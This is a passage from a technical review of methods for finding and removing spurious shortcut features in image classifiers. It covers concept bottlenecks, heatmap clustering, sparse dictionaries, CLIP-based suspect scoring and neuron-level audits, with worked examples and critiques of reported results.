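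The bird results are more worrying, because covering the wrong body part affected a score almost as much as covering the right one. In one example, the model still identified the tail colour with the tail covered. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a model had to predict a white tail even when the tail was out of sight. The most reliable way to do that is to recognise the species from the rest of the bird, which reverses the intended order of predicting the concepts first and then using them to predict the species.

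Raman and colleagues also proved that correlated concepts make such detectors possible. Suppose the model can already detect several other concepts perfectly, and s of them serve as clues to concept j. Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of the images, and when it is present, it gives the right value of j with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem states that some detector can then predict j from the other concepts alone, with

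error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With five clues, each present in half the images and 95% reliable, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. A detector for "white feathers" could therefore be 92% accurate without using the feathers. The second term is the chance that no clue is present, and it appears to require that the clues occur independently. Five clues that always appear together would lower the bound no more than one clue does. The theorem shows that such a detector exists, but not that training will find it.

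Several remedies for locality leakage failed. Stopping training early reduced the leakage but also accuracy. Penalising large weights and training on adversarially altered pictures could not bring it below 0.6 without reducing accuracy, and adding a direct connection from the input to the label did not help. More varied training data improved the second measure, which fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes once the data included half of the available combinations of concepts. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since two white tails can look different.

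### Concepts that usually occur together

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) measured how strong a correlation between concepts must be to cause problems. They generated pictures containing two to four of six solid shapes and varied how often two of the shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), appeared together. They then tested the concept detectors on pictures without that correlation.

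The torus detector stayed accurate throughout, but the icosphere detector deteriorated once the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier with less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere, so the model had apparently learned the easier shape and used it for both. Correlating two shapes could also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders fell to about 81%, perhaps because the model normally learns shared features for cubes and cylinders.

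An ordinary test set did not reveal the problem because it had the same correlation. Heidemann and colleagues therefore split the test images into two sets, those that contain both or neither of a pair of concepts and those that contain exactly one. A sound detector should be about equally accurate on both sets. On CUB, the accuracy gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. This check needs only concept labels, but for traffic signs only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts had enough images of each kind.

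Giving more weight in training to images with exactly one of the two shapes raised the accuracy on icospheres. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised it from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. At a correlation of 1 there are no such images, so reweighting cannot help.

### Deleting concepts and retraining

CBDebug applies a similar idea to spurious features that a person has recognised. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) introduced it in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* for models that do not need human concept labels, and used two such models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net finds its own concepts and presents them as groups of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM scores images for written concepts such as "beach" or "hooked beak", using a network trained to match images with text.

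A person marks the spurious concepts, and the program deletes them. The program then records how strongly each training image activated the deleted concepts. This turns a single judgement, such as "beach is irrelevant", into a label for every image.

Next, the program makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between beaches and waterbirds. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability η that a combination of activations and class comes from the shuffled copy. It then gives each image the weight η / (1 − η). Waterbirds without a beach are much more common in the shuffled copy than in the real data, so they get a high weight.

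The table shows the average weights on the Waterbirds dataset for one participant's choices. The last column, calculated from the group sizes, gives the weights that would remove the correlation completely.

| Group | Training images | CBDebug's weight | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
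| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to about 61%, but only about 12% of landbirds are on water. Much of the correlation between bird type and background therefore remains, probably because the concept scores label the background imperfectly.

The program then adds pieces of the deleted concepts to images with low weights and leaves their class labels unchanged. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

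Six computer science graduate students did the marking. Besides Waterbirds, they worked on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures in which the spurious feature is whether the picture was taken indoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, penalises a model for responding to patches that users have rejected. It does not work with Post-hoc CBM.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
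|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug without altered images | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone made Post-hoc CBM worse, much as deleting the background in the duck example left the wrong constant. CBDebug improved all four models and beat ProtoPDebug on both datasets where the two could be compared. The results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the small deficit against the version without altered images means little. Participants agreed on only about half of the concepts to delete from Post-hoc CBM.

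Some of the improvement does not require human feedback. Learning from Failure, which uses the course of training to infer which images are problematic, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift with PIP-Net. Human feedback therefore added about four percentage points to the Waterbirds result and one to the MetaShift result.

Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, mark the concepts for Post-hoc CBM. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 58.3% on Waterbirds, from 84.5% to 87.5% on MetaShift and from 8.7% to 51.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On the ISIC skin lesions, AUROC rose from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58. Automatic marking seems to work about as well as the students' marking, at least when the concepts are words and the spurious ones are as obvious as "beach".

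The concept lists also looked better after CBDebug. Ordinary retraining had replaced deleted backgrounds with new ones, such as "bamboo". After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". Few waterbirds have orange napes, so the "orange nape" score may measure something other than nape colour. CBDebug retrains only the label layer of Post-hoc CBM, so a concept detector that responded to water before the repair still does. In the sessions with students, the repaired model's worst-group accuracy was still about 22 percentage points below its average accuracy.

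### Compared with testing a finished model

A bottleneck has two advantages over a post hoc test such as TCAV. The label layer receives only the concept scores, so its weights describe a step of the model's computation, while a CAV may point in the wrong direction. The bottleneck's concept detectors are also more accurate. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network.

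There is also some evidence that concept bottlenecks reduce reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Koh and colleagues argue that because many species share a concept such as "black wings", the concept appears on many backgrounds and is only weakly correlated with each. This protection would be weaker for a concept that nearly coincides with the class, as webbed feet do with waterbirds.

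Even in this favourable case, the detectors seem to have relied partly on the shortcut. They got about 7% of the concepts wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs, although the pasted pictures may also have been harder. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, state that avoiding this requires concept scores that stay the same when the shortcut changes. A different scanner, for example, may change a patient's score for bone spurs even though the patient's bones are the same. They point out that nobody can test this condition without knowing the shortcut.

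They also describe how a strict bottleneck can lose relevant information. A model for lung disease had learned to use a narrowed windpipe known as a saber-sheath trachea. This sign is relevant, but most clinicians would leave it off a list of concepts, so a bottleneck built from their list could not use it as a named concept.

The detectors therefore need the same checks as any other probe. Adding suspected shortcuts to the list of concepts also helps. If a model has a "hospital tag" score, the label layer can give it a visible weight. With only medical concepts on the list, the tag can influence the diagnosis only through the scores for those concepts, where its influence is harder to see.

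## Searching for concepts that nobody has listed

When Adebayo and colleagues ran TCAV with only the parts of the hand as concepts, it did not detect the hospital tag. An engineer who does not suspect the tag needs a method that proposes candidate concepts. Such methods split a model's behaviour into recurring patterns and then pick out those that look suspicious. The second step is harder because legitimate features, such as beaks, also produce recurring patterns. Researchers usually test these methods on data with a known spurious feature, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, without giving the method that information.

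### Grouping heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a model's heatmaps into groups. The auditor computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks each one to a coarse grid, such as 20 by 20 squares. A program then links each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k grows with the logarithm of the number of pictures (about 7 for 1,000 pictures). The groups can be read from a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

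L = D − W

The matrix W has a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 everywhere else. D lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L are a set of numbers that characterise that matrix, and the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups of heatmaps.

Suppose three heatmaps are bright on the horse, three are bright on the copyright tag, and every heatmap is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one horse heatmap is also linked to one tag heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The groups are no longer completely separate, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still reveals them. (The researchers used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

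SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures: one with horses and riders, one with hurdles, and two with the copyright tag. The tag groups did not appear when the researchers grouped the pictures without heatmaps, or when they used the neural network's heatmaps instead. The grouping therefore reflected what the classifier used as well as what the pictures contained.

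The tag formed two groups because it was in different places on the grid in portrait and landscape pictures. SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so it might not find a group for a metal token whose position varies from one X-ray to the next, or for a difference in contrast.

SpRAy needs only the model and pictures of each class, but it has no rule for telling a suspect group from a legitimate one, so a person has to look at the groups and decide. To choose where to look first, Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the 20 PASCAL classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second, and the classifier did rely on spurious features for both. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not report a hit rate.

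Reading eigenvalues by hand is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) gave each class a separability score, which compares the distance between its groups with the spread within them. They tested the score on ten versions of a set of handwritten digits. For each version, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit and trained a network on that version. They then coloured every test image to see which networks had learned the shortcut.

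The networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 tended to mistake other coloured digits for their own, and all five had high scores. The network for 8 often made the same mistake, but its score was close to zero, so the method missed a clear shortcut. The network for 1 had a high score although colour confused it comparatively little, so that score may be a false alarm. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers kept a separate heatmap for each colour channel, whereas ordinary heatmaps add the channels together.

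On ImageNet, the researchers inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artefact. In the other two sets, the score predicted artefacts little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained them. They judged by eye whether a class had an artefact, so these results do not establish that the model used each artefact.

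The suspicious group can be less distinct than groups of ordinary images. For the class "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious group, which showed men's bare upper bodies, ranked third of 32. Anders and colleagues found it only when they grouped heatmaps of an intermediate layer instead of the pixels.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy on data in which very few images broke the spurious correlation, and report that it worked poorly with this imbalance and with complex features. One reason may be that a group of fewer than eight heatmaps cannot be completely separate from the rest if each heatmap must be linked to seven neighbours.

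### Splitting activations into directions

An auditor can also search the activations directly. The simplest approach is to look for outliers, but shortcuts may not produce any. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes in a set of small photographs, trained a network and ranked the aeroplanes by how unusual their activations were. The ranking detected the patched images barely better than chance, with an AUROC just above 0.5. When they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "airplane", the AUROC was 1.0. A patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so its activation is not unusual. The first network may also have hardly used the patch.

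Other methods rewrite every activation as a sum of a few directions and examine the directions one by one. One such method is non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of A is the activation for one piece of an image, each column of W is a direction, and U records how strongly each direction is present in each piece. A program alternates between improving U with W fixed and improving W with U fixed until the squared error stops falling.

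Suppose the method has found the directions (1, 0, 1) for feathers and (1, 1, 0) for water. The activation (3, 1, 2) is then 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0), or two parts feathers and one part water. Because directions can add but never cancel, each one tends to correspond to a recognisable part of the image. The method requires activations without negative numbers, which many networks produce because they set negative values to zero after each layer.

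A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops this requirement and uses a much larger dictionary:

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + e

Here a is the activation, each d is a direction, each f is its strength on this input (zero or more), b is a bias that is the same for every input, and e is the error. Together, a direction and its strength form an SAE feature. A small network calculates the strengths from a, and training minimises

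‖e‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero, so each input has a short description even if the dictionary contains thousands of directions. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and larger errors. If the information about a shortcut ends up in the error term e, no SAE feature will reveal it.

Neither method names its directions, so the auditor looks at the examples in which a direction is strongest and works out what they have in common. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) partly automated this step using an image classifier with a very large vocabulary. The researchers gave it the 100 strongest image pieces for each direction and kept the ten most common labels. In Waterbirds, the labels for one direction included "bamboo" and "lesser bullrush", and those for another included "wave", "sea" and "blue whale".

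Such names can mislead. Some pieces labelled "coast" showed the edge of a bird against the sea, and a direction for autumn leaves also responded to a bird's wing with similar colouring. The examples a direction responds to most strongly reveal little about what it responds to weakly, and these weaker responses may account for most of its effect on a model's accuracy.

### Flagging a direction by a gradient step

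Vitry and colleagues wanted to find spurious features in a model that the auditor can run but not retrain. Their method needs images with class labels, but no labels for the spurious feature. For each class, it takes the images that the model assigned to that class, cuts them into pieces and factorises the activations into eight or ten directions.

They first checked whether the spurious feature had its own direction. In Waterbirds, they reliably found a direction whose strongest image pieces showed mostly background. In handwritten digits where each digit usually had its own colour, the best-matching direction had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the known colour direction. The match was weak for networks trained without the colour correlation.

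The next step is to decide which directions are suspect. Suppose the model calls a landbird on a lake a waterbird. The method calculates how the activation would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, and takes one step in that direction:

a′ = a − (step size) × (gradient of the error with respect to a)

If a is (3, 1, 2) and a′ is (2, 0, 2), the step has removed the water direction and left the feathers at 2. When the model misses a waterbird on land, the step should add the water direction instead. The score for a direction and a class is

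score = ½ × (additions per missed example + removals per false alarm)

An addition means a direction's strength rises from zero, and a removal means it falls to zero. Changes that go the wrong way reduce the total.

Suppose the model misses 20 waterbirds and wrongly reports a waterbird 10 times. If the step adds water in 16 of the misses and removes it in 6 of the false alarms, the score is ½ × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. Webbed feet should score lower. If their direction is already active in 12 of the misses, the step can add it in at most the other 8, a fraction of 0.4. Vitry and colleagues treat any direction with a score above 0.55 as spurious.

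The rule assumes that the model detects the legitimate features even when it gets the class wrong. If the model misses ducks because tall grass hides their feet, the step may add webbed feet to nearly all of those images, giving a legitimate feature a high score.

The table shows the number of directions flagged per network and the average size of their correlation with the known spurious feature, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The averages include only statistically significant correlations.

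| Network | Audit images | Directions flagged | Correlation, flagged | Correlation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, learned colour | Same colours as in training | 4.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Digits, learned colour | Colours at random | 5.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Digits, learned colour | Colours reassigned | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Digits, no colour shortcut | Colours linked to digits | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
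| Digits, no colour shortcut | Colours at random | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Waterbirds | Same correlation as in training | 4.3 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | Same correlation as in training | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The flagged directions in the first three rows are clearly related to colour, but the method missed many of the colours. Each of the ten digits had its own colour. If each flagged direction stands for one colour, the method missed at least four of the ten in an average run, even with the most favourable audit images. It never found grey, the colour of the nines, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default.

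The fourth and fifth rows show false alarms. At Vitry and colleagues' own cut-off of 0.55, their method flagged one or two directions per network that had almost nothing to do with colour. They still conclude that the method does not find a bias where there is none, because no direction in these networks scored above 0.7. The false alarms are a small share of the 80 or so candidates, but an auditor who gets two flagged directions from an unknown model cannot tell whether they are false alarms.

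The best result is on Waterbirds, but that test was not fully blind, because the researchers used the dataset's known backgrounds to choose the cut-off and the size of the image pieces. They then applied the same settings to CelebA, where sex is the spurious feature for hair colour. There, the flagged directions were only slightly more correlated with sex than the others, and none had a correlation above 0.4.

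Sex affects many parts of a face, but the method examines small pieces. The flagged directions included lips, eye make-up, hairlines and hair texture. Each may carry a little information about sex, and together they can carry much more. Suppose ten independent directions each differ between men and women by 0.3 standard deviations. Each correlates with sex at only about 0.15, but their sum correlates at 0.43. A linear probe trained on sex labels would combine them, but an auditor who has such labels already suspects that the model relies on sex.

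The strongest examples for one of the flagged "blond" directions were of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the direction represents the hair's length or shape instead of its colour, since much of the hair was long. The flag could also be a false alarm, because the model is supposed to detect blond hair.

The method also depends on the model making mistakes on the audit images. If every waterbird in those images is on water, the model will rarely misclassify one for lack of water, so the water direction may get a low score even if the model relies on it heavily. Vitry and colleagues suggest collecting deliberately difficult images when a model makes few errors.

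### Reading suspects from a classifier's weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, called WASP in an earlier version, which does not need examples of the model's mistakes. BEE is designed for models such as CLIP, which turn both images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space. A photograph of a lake and the word "lake" get similar lists, so any direction in this space can be compared with words.

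The auditor trains a linear classifier on the image lists. Each class has its own set of weights, which starts as the list for the class name. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the class. If most of the waterbirds pictured are on water, the weights for "waterbird" move towards "lake" as well as towards the birds' own features.

To get candidates, a program writes captions for the training images and extracts key phrases from them. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove every phrase that describes one of the classes. BEE scores each remaining phrase c for class k:

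score = wₖ · c − (the smallest such product for any class)

Here wₖ is the set of trained weights for class k. If "lake" has a product of 0.30 with the waterbird weights and 0.05 with the landbird weights, its score for "waterbird" is 0.25. If "photo" has products of 0.30 and 0.29, its score is 0.01. The program sorts the scores from highest to lowest, draws a straight line from the first to the last, and puts the cut-off where the curve of sorted scores is farthest below the line.

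The score uses only the final weights, not how much they changed during training. A phrase can therefore score highly because CLIP already associated it with the class name. For example, "waterbird" contains the word "water". Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally distinguish between what the model learned from the new data and what it had learned before. The cut-off is also relative, since it depends on the shape of the curve and not on how much the classifier relies on a phrase.

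On Waterbirds, the candidate spurious features that BEE listed included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it listed "man" for people who are not blond. BEE found the known spurious feature in both datasets, but Păduraru and colleagues do not report what share of its candidates were correct. B2T, another method, which looks for words common in the captions of misclassified images, also found both features.

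Some of the other concepts that BEE flagged as spurious may not be. It listed "dark" for people who are not blond, but the word may simply describe their hair. For a dataset of online comments, it listed "hate" and "troll" as spurious signs of an offensive comment, but both seem relevant to whether a comment is offensive. Whether BEE flags a concept depends mostly on the language model's filter, which is based on the phrase and not on how the classifier uses it.

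BEE's clearest advantage over methods that need mistakes appeared when Păduraru and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. They trained one classifier normally and penalised others for treating certain phrases differently from class to class. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% with normal training, 46.6% with a penalty on random phrases that had passed the filter, and 57.9% with a penalty on the phrases that BEE had flagged. BEE had evidently found relevant phrases without any images that broke the correlation between bird and background.

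They also applied BEE to an ImageNet classifier. Nobody has a complete list of the spurious features in ImageNet, so they chose three features they suspected were spurious. They generated 1,000 pictures of an animal with each feature, and another 1,000 of the animal alone. The last column shows how often the classifier predicted the class associated with the feature, although no object of that class was in the picture.

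| Animal | Suspect | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with suspect | Named the absent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The drop in correct answers is weak evidence, because any second subject gives the classifier another possible answer. A picture of teachers and a peafowl would have been a useful control. The last column is more convincing, at least for the firemen. Shrimp look somewhat like lobsters, so the third result may be ordinary confusion between similar animals. Other ImageNet models unrelated to CLIP were also affected. ResNet50, for example, recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the pictures with firemen. The three suspects are selected examples, so they do not show how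 many of BEE's other suspects would pass the same test.

A shortcut outside ImageNet had a much smaller effect. In written reports of chest X-rays, BEE linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". When Păduraru and colleagues added the phrase to every report, the share of disease cases the classifier recognised fell by 2.2%.

BEE can only flag features that the captions mention. A captioning program would probably not mention the small "MGH" in the corner of a hand X-ray, and it would be even less likely to mention the image's contrast. The method also assumes that a shortcut corresponds to a direction in the final layer. Păduraru and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that spurious and legitimate features tend to be linearly separable there.

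### Concepts that matter to the model but rarely occur with the class

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for suspects in the connections between a model's layers. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and update a list of numbers for each patch in every layer. One part of each layer, the MLP, processes each patch separately. Chen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using a dictionary of concepts:

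zˡ = φ(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹z¹ + D²z² + … + Dˡzˡ

In layer l, the matrix Eˡ maps the MLP's input xˡ to concept strengths, and the function φ sets all but a few of them to zero, which gives zˡ. The matrices D turn the concept strengths from this layer and all earlier ones into a prediction ŷˡ of the MLP's output. Unlike an SAE, which describes the activations in one layer, the transcoder also learns how concepts in one layer affect later ones.

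The link between two concepts depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every image. If the first concept writes (1, 0, 2) into the model and the second responds to (0.5, 1, 1), their link is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5. Many links are accidental, because they connect concepts that are never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each link by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. If that share is 10%, the link of 2.5 becomes 0.25.

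To check that these weighted links matter, they took 50 ImageNet classes and, for each class, set the ten most strongly linked concepts to their average values. This lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 60% to 22%. Choosing the concepts by unweighted links lowered it only to 48%, and choosing them at random did not lower it at all.

A concept is suspect if it is strongly linked to the class but seldom active in pictures of it. A concept that is often active but weakly linked is merely common, and Chen and colleagues call a concept causal if it is both strongly linked and often active. They measure how often concepts occur together in pictures of the class from three large collections, to reduce the influence of any one collection. The method doesn't need labels for the spurious feature or examples that the model gets wrong.

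They report only two discoveries, that the model relies on graffiti to recognize the class "freight car" and on bird feeders to recognize "hummingbird". Earlier research had found both, which is encouraging, but two examples do not show how often the method is right. They also used Waterbirds, but they sorted the training images by background before looking for the relevant concepts, so that experiment does not test whether the method can discover an unknown feature.

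The rule also conflicts with their reason for weighting the links. They found that a strong unweighted link between concepts that rarely occur together is often accidental, yet the rule uses a strong link and rare co-occurrence to identify suspects. The conflict disappears if graffiti is common on freight cars in the model's training pictures and rare elsewhere. But the model was trained on ImageNet, one of the three collections, so the comparison is only partly independent. The transcoder also imitates only the MLPs, and captures the exchange of information between patches only indirectly.

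Even with perfect measurements, rarity would be an imperfect sign that a feature is spurious. Firemen often appear with fire trucks, and waterbirds on water, so the rule could classify both shortcuts as causal. A narrowed windpipe is a real sign of lung disease, but the rule could flag it as spurious if few patients have it.

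## Audits of trained image and medical models

When researchers audit a model in which nobody planted a shortcut, they have no known correct answer to compare their findings against. Such an audit is only as convincing as the independent check of its findings, and the strength of these checks differs greatly among published audits.

### Aprons, dumbbells and damaged retinas

In an early audit, Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV and used it to test two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, for sensitivity to colours, textures, objects, gender and race. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, but others suggested shortcuts. "Female" had a high score for the class "apron", and one of the race concepts had a high score for "ping-pong ball". For "dumbbell", "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

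Two of these findings have some outside support. Other researchers had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race, and a picture generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron had shown an arm holding the weight. The agreement is encouraging because the earlier work used different methods. But Kim and colleagues did not remove the arms from any pictures to see whether the classifier's predictions changed. They offer no comparison for aprons, and a CAV for "female" that had also picked up indoor scenes might have scored just as highly.

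They also audited a medical model that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of level 2.

Kim and colleagues supported this finding by noting that the model often graded level 1 patients as level 2. However, a high concept score at level 1 means that the aneurysms raise the model's score for level 1. On its own, that should cause the opposite mistake, with the model grading level 2 patients too low. The finding fits the errors only if the aneurysms raise the level 2 score even more, and the level 1 results cannot show that.

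A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance at level 1. Her opinion is good evidence that the model should not rely on them there, but no evidence that it does. Aneurysms are also a real sign of the disease, so the fault would be giving a medical feature the wrong weight, not relying on a spurious one.

### Scoring every neuron against two lists

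TCAV gives no information about the parts of a model that the auditor's concepts do not cover. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, SemanticLens, that starts from the model's neurons. Each neuron produces one of the numbers in an activation, or one map of numbers in an image network. SemanticLens finds the 30 images that activate a neuron most strongly and crops each one to the region that contributed to the activation. It then passes the crops through an image-text model such as CLIP and averages the results into a single list of numbers, ϑ.

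The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for the class and another of spurious ones. The neuron's valid score is

valid score = largest value, over the valid concepts, of [cos(concept, ϑ) − cos(empty text, ϑ)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Subtracting the similarity to an empty text removes ϑ's general resemblance to text. The spurious score is calculated the same way, using the list of spurious concepts. Suppose the closest valid concept to a neuron's ϑ is "curved horns", with a similarity of 0.18, and the closest spurious concept is "palm tree", with 0.27. If the similarity to the empty text is 0.20, the valid score is −0.02 and the spurious score is 0.07, so the neuron seems to detect palm trees.

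This is a problem only if the neuron affects the prediction. SemanticLens measures this effect by tracing the class score back through the network, with the technique that Achtibat and colleagues used on the age-prediction model. A person then inspects any important neuron that matches neither list.

Dreyer and colleagues used this procedure to audit how a ResNet50 recognises oxen. Their first list contained concepts such as horns, ploughing and grassland, but some of the important neurons matched none of them. The images that activated these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs, for instance when a farmer is ploughing a field. The researchers added all three to the list of spurious concepts, which also included carts. In the second round, neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the answer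 "ox", as did neurons for horns and fur.

The descriptions of individual neurons are not always reliable. The paper links neuron 179 in the same layer to long-furred animals on grass in one passage and to Indian people in another. One of these may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both. If it responds to both, averaging its 30 images would give a ϑ that describes neither well.

The researchers then checked the result without using the neurons. They generated pictures that contained the spurious cues but were not meant to contain an ox, and compared the model's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen. For pictures with a single cue, the AUROC was above 0.98, so the real photographs nearly always scored higher. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91. For more than half of these pictures, "ox" was among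 the model's five highest-scoring classes out of 1,000.

A single cue therefore seldom misleads the model, but the effects of the cues add up. The test does not isolate the three cues, because a picture of someone pulling a cart along a country road resembles an ox photograph in other ways too. An image generator may also add an ox to such a scene, so someone has to check the pictures for oxen.

A comparison with a second network, VGG-16, gives stronger evidence about the palm trees. VGG-16 had important neurons for carts and savanna, but none for palm trees. Both networks gave fairly high "ox" scores to pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart across a savanna, with AUROCs below 0.9. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as the neuron scores had predicted.

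Dreyer and colleagues also examined 26 other ImageNet classes and found none in which every important neuron matched a valid concept. The ResNet used snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". These findings have less support than the one about oxen because the generated pictures tested only the ox class. The standard is also strict, since one unmatched neuron makes a class fail, and the result depends on which concepts the lists include. "Running through snow" counts as a valid concept for the red fox and "open water view" for a pier, but snow is treated as invalid for the shovel.

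### Combinations of cues

The ox pictures show why it can be misleading to test one cue at a time. Suppose a model answers "ship" whenever the following sum is at least 2, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

2 × (hull) + 1 × (harbour) + 1 × (sea)

A photograph with a hull, a harbour and the sea scores 4. If an auditor removes any one of them, the score is still at least 2 and the model still answers "ship", so she might conclude that the model does not rely on any of them. But the harbour and the sea are enough to produce that answer without a hull.

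Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such combinations in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is sufficient for the model's answer when every other concept on the list is erased, such as {hull} or {harbour, sea} in the example. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer, such as {hull, harbour} or {hull, sea}. In both cases, the set must stop meeting its definition if any concept is dropped from it. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and one of the paper's algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together.

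To erase a concept, the researchers translate the model's activation into CLIP's space with a linear formula, remove the direction that corresponds to the concept's name, and translate the result back. They then check whether the model's answer has changed. A list of 200 concepts has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to test, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model's original answer into a different one. Under this assumption, one test is enough to decide whether a set is sufficient, and they can focus the search on small sets.

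One study applied a concept-based explanation method to CLIP and to versions of ResNet18 and VGG19, using satellite images and photographs of animals and vehicles. The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for the classification of some pictures of ships, as was "forest" for some pictures of deer. For most groups of images, ten or fewer explanations covered every image in the group. Most explanations consisted largely of relevant concepts, but a considerable share also included irrelevant ones, such as water in pictures of ships.

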